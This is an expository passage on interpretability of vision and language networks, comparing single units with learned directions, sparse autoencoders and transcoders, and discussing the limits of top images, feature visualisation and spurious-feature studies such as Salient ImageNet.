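Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the largest computer vision test with human participants in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They took 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, and paired each unit with a direction. To find the direction, they collected the 300 images that activated the unit most and factorised the whole layer's activations for those images into ten directions. They kept the one that was most often the strongest.

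In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit or direction, and nine on the left that activated it least. Two more images appeared in the middle, and the participant had to pick the one that shared a visual element with the images on the right. Each person did 40 trials, either all with units or all with directions. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the 15,720 responses of the 393 who passed their checks.

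A participant can sometimes solve a trial without knowing what the unit detects. If the images on the left all show monkeys, for example, the participant may only need to pick the image without a monkey. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore chose images on the left that showed, as far as possible, the same kinds of things as those on the right. In the third, they added synthesised images.

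| Experiment | People analysed | Correct with directions | Correct with units | Trials solved without guessing, directions | Trials solved without guessing, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 67% | 58% |
| 2. Matched kinds of image | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 70% | 52% |
| 3. With synthesised images | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% | 60% | 48% |

The last two columns correct for guessing. A participant who guesses is right half the time, so if people guess whenever they can't see the common element, the share of trials in which they see it is twice their accuracy minus one. On this estimate, directions have an advantage of 9 to 18 percentage points, about twice the difference in raw scores, but people also saw a common element in about half of the trials with units.

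All three differences were statistically significant, though the first was barely so (p = 0.04). Directions had a larger advantage in deeper layers. The gap was widest in the second experiment, but Colin and colleagues couldn't show that matching the images had made a difference (p = 0.13). They often had to settle for broad matches, such as another animal instead of the same species.

The task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, which Colin and colleagues call only a loose proxy for interpretability. Someone who correctly groups a picture of a yellow tram with nine similar ones may still not know whether the direction responds to trams, to yellow or to overhead wires.

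The comparison also favours the directions in two ways. First, Colin and colleagues fitted the directions to a set of images and kept the most common one, but used each unit unchanged. A direction that describes only the largest group among the images that most activate a unit will look more coherent than the unit, but it leaves out the other groups the unit responds to. Second, they drew the images for a unit from all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, but drew those for a direction from 2,900 already selected by the unit's activation. Images that activate the direction strongly but the unit only moderately were therefore excluded, and some of them might have looked quite different.

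Smaller studies also favor directions over neurons, but they raise similar doubts. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) groups a unit's top images by their activations and reports that the images lie much closer to the direction learned from their group than to the unit's axis. This is almost inevitable because the method derives the direction from those same images.

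Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automatically scored the interpretability of a unit or direction by the average similarity of the five images that most excite it. They grouped a layer's activations into 256 clusters and took the direction of each cluster's centre. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. But clustering groups images with similar activations, so we would expect the images along a cluster's direction to look alike. The score also agreed with human judgements mainly in early layers, so Klindt and colleagues concentrated on the first block of the network. Directions had much the same advantage in three sets of recordings from the brain's visual system, which suggests that superposition might occur there too.

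### Do directions matter more to the output?

Colin and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on the directions. For each image, they set the amount of a direction, or the activation of a unit, to zero and measured the change in y, the network's score for its answer before the scores become probabilities:

Δy = y − y′

where y′ is the score after the change. They averaged this drop over the 300 images that activated the unit or direction most. Removing directions lowered the score significantly more than removing units, except in the first of the network's four blocks, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They concluded that the network relies more on the directions.

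The difference may reflect only how much activity each removal takes away. Suppose an image activates 100 units at a strength of 1, and each adds 0.1 to the score, for a total of 10. Zeroing one unit lowers the score by 0.1. Zeroing a direction that runs evenly through all 100 units lowers it by 10. The direction seems a hundred times as important only because zeroing it removes a hundred times as much activity, and the effect relative to the activity removed is the same in both cases.

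Removing a direction is likely to take away much of the layer's activity, because matrix factorisation looks for directions that together account for as much of that activity as possible. With only ten directions, the most common one has to cover a large share. A fairer test would compare removals of equal size, for instance by zeroing enough units to take away as much activity as removing the direction does. Bau and colleagues' experiment with ski resorts shows that removing a small group of units can also have a large effect. Even a fair test would show only that the direction influences the score, not that the network decides using the visual element people see in the direction's top images.

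### Different runs find different features

If learned directions are the network's real building blocks, separate attempts to find them should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer and the same text, changing only the random *seed*, which sets the starting weights. With about 131,000 features per autoencoder, trained on a feed-forward network in the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating such a set of features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

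The disagreement matters less if the features that change are unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

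Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features reflect something stable across runs. Suppose a network represents something with two numbers, which can vary over a whole plane. Any two non-parallel directions in that plane are enough to describe every point in it, just as a map can use north and east or northeast and northwest. One run may produce the first pair and another run the second. Their features then cover the same plane, but hardly any of them match. In such a case, a set of directions is a better unit of explanation than any one of them.

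Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data there is. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them. If every photograph of the grandmother also shows her red hat, a single direction for both reconstructs the activations as well as two directions would, and is simpler.

Hindupur and colleagues show that the type of autoencoder also matters, because each works only for concepts arranged in a particular way. The simplest design and JumpReLU can find a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but it uses the same number of directions for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may vary in dimension. Other researchers have found that language models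 represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions, while the difference between true and false may take only one. In Hindupur and colleagues' experiments with artificial data and real activations, autoencoders missed concepts that weren't arranged the way their design requires.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, lists instability across seeds as a recognised problem, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that split into narrower ones.

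It is also hard to tell which of two sets of features is better. For their study *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of autoencoder on the activations of three vision networks for three collections of images, which gave 27 combinations. They scored each combination with several existing measures and with an automated test:

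1. A captioning model describes each of the 16 squares of an image in words.
2. A language model reads the captions of five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation for each square, and proposes what the feature responds to.
3. Using this explanation, a language model predicts the feature's activation for each square of ten other images, half of them strongly activating and half random.
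4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although all the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well. The scores did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including the "monosemanticity score", which measures the similarity between images that activate a feature. Two measures that should both indicate good features can therefore rank the same autoencoders differently.

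The captions may also lower the scores, because they leave out much of what is in the image. To check the test, Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to do the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The autoencoders may also be part of the reason for low scores. In the simplest type, about half of the features were active at a time, which is a dense code. The researchers didn't score the networks' own units, so the results don't show that units would have done better.

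### The case for ordinary units

Language models are where researchers have used learned directions most, and also where units have made the strongest comeback. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many parts of Llama 3.1 8B are needed to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". A *circuit* is a set of parts that together produce such a behaviour. To test one, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

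faithfulness = (m₁ − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the intact model's preference for the correct verb, m₁ is the preference with only the circuit working normally, and m₀ is the preference with all the parts at their averages. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1. In the reverse test, they fixed the circuit itself and left the rest working, and the same ratio should then be near 0.

About 200 feed-forward units came close to passing both tests perfectly. That is less than one in 2,000 of the model's more than 450,000 such units. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

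Earlier researchers had found units much worse for this purpose, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, the earlier comparisons used the feed-forward layer's output, where a further set of weights has already mixed the units together. Measuring the units directly after the non-linear step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, as the idea of a privileged basis predicts. Second, Arora and colleagues used a better method for estimating how much each part contributes to the answer. With the older method, units still needed somewhat larger circuits than learned features did.

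They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 units. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Multiplying the activation of a single unit in the "say a capital" group by a factor between 0 and 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

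Even in a small circuit, a unit may not have a single meaning. One unit in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is associated with words that end in "un". The six groups are easy to interpret partly because the researchers chose 23 units by hand and left out the other 234.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what learned features consist of. They studied *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. Each learned feature has one direction that it reads from the layer's input and one that it writes to the output. Each unit also has one of each if its positive and negative activations are counted as two separate units. They called a learned feature a "neuron feature" if both of its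 directions nearly matched those of the same unit.

In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6–37% of all learned features, with higher shares in larger models. They were active so much more often than the other features that they accounted for 58–83% of all activity. Much of what these transcoders found in late layers was units that the model already had. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

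Neuron features were also much more stable than the others across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. With 256,000 learned features, about 14,200 were neuron features, and 89% of these reappeared in the second run, compared with only about 3% of the others. The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's similarity to the real layer in how the output responds to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone also about 0.3, and the rest about 0.05. The whole transcoder's low score is a reason for caution, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output fairly well without working in the same way.

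In another experiment, they started training from the units' directions instead of the usual random ones. The share of learned features in one layer that read roughly the same direction as a unit rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same level of error. The training objective therefore doesn't determine whether learned features line up with units, which is another way the decomposition isn't unique. A learned feature that matches no unit may only reflect its random starting point.

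But units can't do everything that learned features can. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and picked the best unit and the best learned feature for each. The learned feature activated most strongly on the right phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, while the unit did so for almost none. Yet the units had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.988 for detecting the same phrases, which looks excellent. As with AlexNet's monarch unit, a unit can score well at separating a rare category from everything else and still produce many false alarms.

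At their highest activations, units also looked about as coherent as learned features, but over their full range they responded to more unrelated things. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three units with several meanings were active in one layer, and none was specific to red. The transcoder had features for red, each combining two to four units. A direction describes this example more clearly, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original model represents such features.

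Units are therefore a good starting point for tracing a computation through feed-forward layers, and learned directions are more useful for finding narrow concepts. The residual stream is different because it has no privileged axes. The same distinction applies to vision transformers, which process images with a design like that of language models. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) studied how these networks represent the orientation of lines, using autoencoder features as their main units of analysis. They used feed-forward units when they needed to follow the same unit across training stages.

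### Do sparse autoencoders bring grandmother cells back?

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to give each concept its own element, which looks like a return to the local code. Researchers have reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for text in Hebrew and, in vision models, for barbers and the shadows of dogs. The bridge feature is about as specific as a grandmother cell. It should also pass Thorpe's test, since an observer can interpret its activation without looking at other features.

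*Sparsey* (2016), which describes a model of how the brain might recognise events, calls an older form of sparse coding "localist" because each feature has one unit, even though several units are active for any one input. Like the code formed by the letter units in the word-recognition model, this code is local for features and distributed for inputs. A photograph of the grandmother would activate several learned features at once, so these features are closer to Barlow's cardinal cells than to Lettvin's mother cells.

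Lettvin's cells and the elements of a sparse autoencoder differ mainly in where they are. The cells his surgeon removed were part of the patient's brain, while the autoencoder's elements belong to a second network, which researchers attach to the original network after its training and can disconnect without changing what the original network does. In this respect a learned feature is like the lamp on Thomas and French's food machine, which shows which dish is coming but has no part in serving it. The direction that the feature stands for does exist in the original network, as a pattern over many units, most of which also take part in other patterns.

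Removing a learned feature also differs from removing a cell. The experimenter subtracts the feature's direction from the layer's activations, which changes every unit with a weight in that direction and the readings of any overlapping features. The surgeon could delete the mother cells and leave their neighbours alone, but subtracting the grandmother's arrow in the two-unit example would also raise the totals for the sea and the bus.

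The penalty in dictionary learning rewards solutions in which few elements are active, so the sparseness of such features is partly the researcher's choice, and their existence is not evidence that the network has a local code. Bowers could still find some comfort in how easily cells for familiar individuals could be built from a distributed code. The monkey neurons that represent faces as positions along axes could feed such cells, and an autoencoder's encoder does something similar with a layer's activations in a single step. But this does not show that a brain or a network has built them.

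The distinction disappears for Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron features, because each closely matches a unit in the model, so subtracting the feature is nearly the same as removing the unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features for a few units that earlier researchers had linked to arithmetic reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Like the cells of Lettvin's patient, these units are part of the network and affect what it does. But they work as a group, and each responds to many different sums, so none is a grandmother cell for a number.

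## Can a neuron's preferred images show which features a vision model uses to decide?

The simplest way to study a unit in a vision model is to look at the images that excite it most. Suppose one unit's top images all show snow, and the model is good at recognising huskies. It is tempting to conclude that the model recognises huskies by the snow around them. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The unit's top images, or an image synthesised to excite it, share a property.
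2. So the unit detects that property.
3. So the model represents the property.
4. So the model uses the property to decide.

A neuron's preferred images give some evidence of what it detects, though this evidence is weaker than it seems. They give almost no evidence of which features the model uses to decide, because that depends on what later layers do with the neuron's activation.

### What top images leave out

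Images that share one property usually share several. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) describe a unit whose top images contain ground, water and sky. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that activate a unit, showed that this unit responded to the ground. For another unit, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. Altering the image to raise that unit's activation further made the wires more prominent.

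Top images also show only what activates a unit most strongly. AlexNet's monarch unit looked like an excellent detector in its top 60 images but responded to many other things. If a unit is polysemantic, its top images can show just one of the things it responds to. For example, if snow activates a unit at 10 and white sofas at 8, its top nine images will all show snow, as long as the collection contains nine good photographs of snow.

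A unit's top images, the ones that excite it most, are a poorer guide to how it responds to less extreme images. Klindt and colleagues had a program choose which of two images excites a unit more by comparing both with the unit's top images. The program became less accurate as they used images with less extreme activations.

### How synthesised images can mislead

Feature visualisation seems to solve the problem of shared properties, because it should add to an image only what excites the unit. The procedure starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. The result often still looks like noise to a person, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother or more natural images, and the finished picture depends partly on those constraints.

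Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's developer can make these pictures show anything at all. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier E, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and three more units:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

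where k is a very large number. For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so A responds to feathers. For a synthesised image, C is zero and A equals D. Anyone who visualises A will therefore see a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every output unit of Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They could shuffle the pictures among the units or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

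Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that stay inactive below that higher level. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. These tricks matter most if a regulator inspects a model whose developer has something to hide.

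Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks, which contain no such trap, also process synthesised images differently from photographs. They synthesised images for the output classes of an unmodified Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored about 0, so the activations from a synthesised cat were no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than the activations from a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

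This is good evidence that a synthesised image doesn't show how the network processes photographs, but weaker evidence that the image shows the wrong property. An image might correctly show that a unit responds to ears and still contain strange textures that activate unusual units in earlier layers. The test also covered only output units in one network, using one visualisation method.

### Why the maximum isn't enough

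Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better search for exciting images can't remove the problem in general. Suppose we know which images excite a unit most and least, and how strongly it responds to each, and we want to predict its response to any other image. If we always guess the midpoint between the two responses, our error is at most half the unit's range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error, or even guarantees that we can tell whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

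A very simple example shows why. Let s be the amount of snow in a photograph and h the amount of husky, each between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

a₁ = 0.9s + 0.1h

a₂ = 0.1s + 0.9h

Both units respond most to an image full of both snow and husky, with an activation of 1, and least to an image with neither, with an activation of 0. But snow without a husky produces 0.9 in one unit and 0.1 in the other. So a unit's most and least exciting images don't determine its weights, even if we know that it only adds up weighted inputs.

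The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible unit. Top images may still be informative about most of the units that training produces.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either giving up maximisation or building networks with a more restricted structure. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes the first approach. It adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have about the same distribution as they do for real reference images. For a unit in the middle of a network, the references are the patches of photographs that excite it most. This discourages the repeated patterns and odd colours that maximisation tends to produce.

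The method also weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. In one example, a unit that responds to ears receives input from a layer where some units respond strongly to the ears and others to the background. Only the activity for the ears is relevant to the ear unit, so the weighted method leaves out most of the background. But the references are still the unit's top images, so the method can't reveal a meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

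Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to choosing images with a cutoff. Strong activations are rare, so many of the images above a cutoff lie only just above it, and a small change in the cutoff can replace them. Instead of excluding everything below a threshold, they give each image x a weight proportional to

p(x) × e^(βs(x))

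where p(x) is how common such an image is, s(x) is its activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. In a simulation, a small change in the target level altered the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with a cutoff as with these weights. For real vision models, they produce the images with a generator that the activation steers. Görgün and colleagues point out a drawback of generators, which is that nobody can tell how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator.

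### What people learn from the images

If preferred images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. In a paper whose title begins *Exemplary Natural Images*, participants saw a unit's preferred images and guessed which of two new images strongly excited it.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that people were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did worse after seeing synthesised images.

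If every top image shows a husky in snow, a participant can pick another husky in snow without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the snow. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with a patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

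The researchers recruited 323 people online, and each person saw only one kind of reference image. People were right 68% of the time with synthesised images and 66–67% with real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. They scored 60% with no reference images, perhaps because covering the main object is often what matters. If people guess whenever they don't know, they knew the answer in about 36% of trials with synthesised images and 20% with none. The images helped, but in most trials people still couldn't tell which part of the photograph the unit responded to.

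The two tests differ in more than the question, so the drop from 92% to about 67% is not an exact measure of the question's effect. Still, we would expect a drop if top images show what tends to accompany a unit's activity much better than they show what causes it. Researchers can test the causes directly, without asking people to guess, by covering or replacing parts of an image.

### Information that is present but unused

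If these tests show that a unit's activation rises with the amount of snow across many kinds of photograph, then the layer contains information about snow, and in a modest sense the model represents it. "Snow" is still only a person's name for what the unit detects, and "bright, grainy surfaces" might be a better one. The model may also represent snow in other units, or represent things that no single unit detects.

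A neuron's preferred images are much weaker evidence of which features the model uses to decide than of what the neuron responds to. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) examines a ResNet-50 trained to sort satellite images into classes such as forest, river and highway. An automatic method labeled 41.65% of the units in one layer "fishing". Removing all of them left accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any of the ten classes. Removing the 29.74% of units labeled "pink" or "purple" had a much greater effect.

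The many "fishing" units therefore did nothing for this task. Accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places in every class, which also suggests that these units hardly respond to satellite images. If so, the labelling method may simply return "fishing" for inactive units, and the mistake would be in the claim about what the units detect.

A model can also represent the right features and still rely on the wrong ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) cites evidence that networks trained in the usual way learn the features that define a class even when they favour ones that merely accompany it. A classifier that uses snow to identify huskies may well have units for their ears and fur but give those units too little weight in its last layer. Retraining only that layer can increase their weight relative to snow.

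### Activation and contribution

Whether a unit matters to the output depends on its activation and on what later layers do with it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, combine the two in a unit's *contribution*. In the simplest version,

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

where h is the unit's activation, y is the network's score for a class, and ∂y/∂h is how much the score rises for each small increase in h. Suppose three units affect the score for "husky":

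| Activation | Effect on the score per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The most active unit hardly affects the answer, and the next most active is strong evidence against a husky. Someone who looked only at activations would pick the wrong units to explain the answer.

The effect per unit of activation can change as the activation rises, so for their main results Melander and colleagues averaged it over ten steps from a neutral starting point. The contributions of all the units in a layer then add up to the score. The researchers calculated these contributions in a ResNet-50 for 50,000 photographs, using the score of the class the network chose.

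Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined, which means many active units contributed little to the answer. Some strongly active units counted against the chosen class. In early layers, a unit that contributed a lot in favour of the class in some parts of an image usually contributed a lot against it in others. This link weakened in later layers.

Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of units that contribute together. In one test, they removed 2% of a layer's units, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with black widow spiders. This greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Keeping only the chosen units produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions identified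 necessary and sufficient units more reliably than groups based on activations.

These removals are important because a contribution only estimates the effect of changing a unit's activation. If two units can do the same job, both may be credited with part of the score, even though removing either one alone would change nothing. A unit can also contribute to a class's score without affecting the decision. For example, a unit that adds 5 to every class's score makes a large contribution to "husky" but can't affect which class scores highest.

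*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a similar measure to choose which units to examine. It finds the ten units most relevant to each of 26 classes and compares them with a list of expected concepts. For brown bears, the list includes thick fur, round ears and curved claws. A relevant unit that matches nothing on the list may detect a feature the model shouldn't be using. Such a unit is a better place to start than one with attractive top images, but someone still has to work out what it detects.

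### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi made the best-known attempt to work out from preferred images which features a model uses. They call a feature *core* if it is always part of the object and *spurious* if it only tends to appear with the object, as fingers do with sticking plasters. They wanted to find spurious features without guessing in advance what they were.

Singla and Feizi began with a *robust* ResNet-50, one trained to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. Units in such networks tend to be easier to interpret. The network's last layer before the output has 2,048 units. For each class, they calculated each unit's average contribution to the class score by multiplying its average activation, over the images that the network assigned to the class, by its weight in that score. They kept the five units with the highest average contributions.

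Singla and Feizi studied five units for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit. For each pair, online workers saw the five images that most activated the unit, with heatmaps and versions altered to raise the activation. Five workers judged whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class. This happened in 160 pairs, across 93 classes. All five units were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts.

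To check that the labels held beyond the top five images, they collected each unit's 65 most activating images from the class. For 95% of the spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps for the most and least activating of these images highlighted the same thing.

Up to this point, the study had only labelled units in a robust network. To find out what other networks use, Singla and Feizi added noise to the parts of the images that the heatmaps marked:

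altered image = image + σ × noise × mask

The mask is close to 1 where the feature is and close to 0 elsewhere. With the noise at σ = 0.25, a person can still easily see what the image shows. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

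This test uses units in one network to find suspicious image regions, then checks directly whether another network is sensitive to them. The direct check makes it much stronger evidence than top images alone. However, the test never changes the units that the study started from, and it doesn't show that the standard network has a water unit. Because noise adds a new pattern as well as hiding the water, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the network needed the water or that noisy water looks like something else.

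Singla and Feizi also compared four standard networks and found about the same drop in accuracy whether the noise covered core or spurious regions. They concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two. A follow-up paper, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), found several faults in this comparison. The earlier study had added the two kinds of noise to different sets of images, the core and spurious masks could overlap, and a network that withstands noise well shows small drops wherever the noise is placed.

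They extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 630 spurious features among 5,000, and changed the measure. For each image, the core region is now a slightly enlarged version of the core mask, and everything outside it counts as spurious. Let c be the network's accuracy with noise outside the core region and s its accuracy with noise on the core region. Their *relative core sensitivity* is

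(c − s) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)), where m = (c + s)/2

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that average accuracy. A ResNet-50 with c = 52.0% and s = 12.1% averages about 32%, so its gap could be at most 64.1 points. Its actual gap is 39.9 points, which gives a score of 39.9/64.1, or about 0.62.

Across 42 networks, the score averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Both averages are above zero, which means noise on the object did more harm than noise elsewhere. The earlier comparison had found no clear difference. Robust training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. This raises a doubt about the method, because the labelled units came from a robust network, which may rely on the background more than standard networks do.

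The follow-up also shows that whether a unit is spurious depends on the class. One unit that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for alpine ibexes, skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes. A spurious feature can also be a good clue. For example, a bright flame can hide the burning match but is still good evidence that a match is there.

### The missing bird feeder

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that examining five single units per class can miss important features. For hummingbirds, the top five units in Singla and Feizi's network all had similar top images, and none revealed the bird feeder. Yet a feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

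Neuhaus and colleagues looked at directions instead. For each training image of a class, they multiplied every activation in the layer by its weight in the class score to get a list of contributions. They then found the directions along which these lists vary most from image to image. The score is a constant plus the contributions of all these directions, so a direction for feeders has a definite effect on the score for "hummingbird". The directions are orthogonal, so they are less likely than the top units to repeat the same feature.

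They also set a higher standard, calling a feature harmful only if it is enough to make the network choose the class when the object is absent. Adding noise to images can't test this, so they searched nine million photographs, and sometimes Flickr, for images that showed the suspicious feature without the object. Four networks labelled feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus plants as "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" was an available class.

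They found 322 harmful features in 233 classes, and collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of these features. These photographs are more convincing than noise because they are ordinary images that a network might encounter. But the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the collection shows that such errors happen but doesn't measure how often.

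They also reduced the errors by subtracting a harmful direction's contribution whenever it raised the score for its class. In a robust ResNet-50, the chance that the class would get a higher probability for a real example than for an image with only the harmful feature rose from 0.63 to 0.76. Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Together with the photographs, this is good evidence that the network used those directions to decide.

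Researchers still use Singla and Feizi's labels despite these criticisms. *LINE* (2026), which has a language model propose names for units, compares some of those names with these labels.

### Auditing the husky claim

Suppose an auditor reports that a model recognises huskies by snow because unit 47 responds to snow. The evidence is that the nine images that activate unit 47 most strongly all show snow. The auditor is claiming both that snow affects the model's decision and that it does so through unit 47. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

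To test whether snow matters, the auditor could take 100 photographs of huskies in snow and replace the background with grass. Editing might itself confuse the model, so a control set should have the snow replaced with different snow. To test whether unit 47 carries the effect, the auditor could process the photographs with new snow but set the unit to the activation it has for the grass version of the same photograph. Controls for this are 20 other units that are about as active on these photographs, each lowered by the same amount. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

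| Photographs and changes to the model | Labelled "husky", out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original snow | 92 |
| New snow | 90 |
| Grass | 60 |
| New snow, unit 47 set to its value for grass | 84 |
| New snow, one of 20 control units lowered instead | 88–90 |
| Grass, unit 47 set to its value for snow | 65 |
| New snow, 12 units that change most, including 47, set to their values for grass | 63 |

The model gets 32 fewer answers right when the original snow is replaced with grass, and two fewer when it is replaced with different snow, so the editing itself doesn't explain the other 30. The background matters, but the model still recognises most huskies on grass. Backgrounds of white sand would show whether it responds to snow or to brightness. The auditor should also put other dogs in the snow. If the model labels nine out of 100 Labradors as huskies in snow and only one on grass, snow makes this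 mistake more likely but is far from enough to cause it.

Unit 47 accounts for about six of the 30 lost answers, more than any control unit, but the auditor used only 100 photographs and should repeat the test on more. Changing 12 units together reproduces 27 of the 30, so most of the effect reaches the output by routes other than unit 47. The auditor would have missed those routes by changing only unit 47.

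The auditor can also trace how unit 47 affects the output. Suppose the unit is in the last layer before the output, and its activation is 4 in snow and 0 on grass. Its weights are 0.5 for "husky", 0.45 for "malamute" and −0.2 for "Labrador". Snow adds 2.0 to the husky score and 1.8 to the malamute score, and subtracts 0.8 from the Labrador score. Through this unit, snow gives huskies an advantage of 2.8 over Labradors but only 0.2 over malamutes, which are also sled dogs. If the unit were in an earlier layer, the auditor would need to find which later units change with it and test those too.

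More accurately, a snowy background makes this model more likely to choose "husky", especially over breeds that seldom appear in snow, and a group of about 12 units in this layer accounts for most of the effect. Unit 47 is one of them, and its top images were a useful clue about where to look.

### A proposed logic of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers studying networks need general rules for moving from observations like these to claims about mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Hu and colleagues propose five principles, plus one about measurement that applies to all the others:

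- *Principle 0: results depend on how researchers measure.* The auditor should check whether unit 47 still seems to detect snow with other images and other visualisation methods.
- *Principle 1: the choice of what to study is a hypothesis.* The right object might be unit 47, the group of 12 units or a direction.
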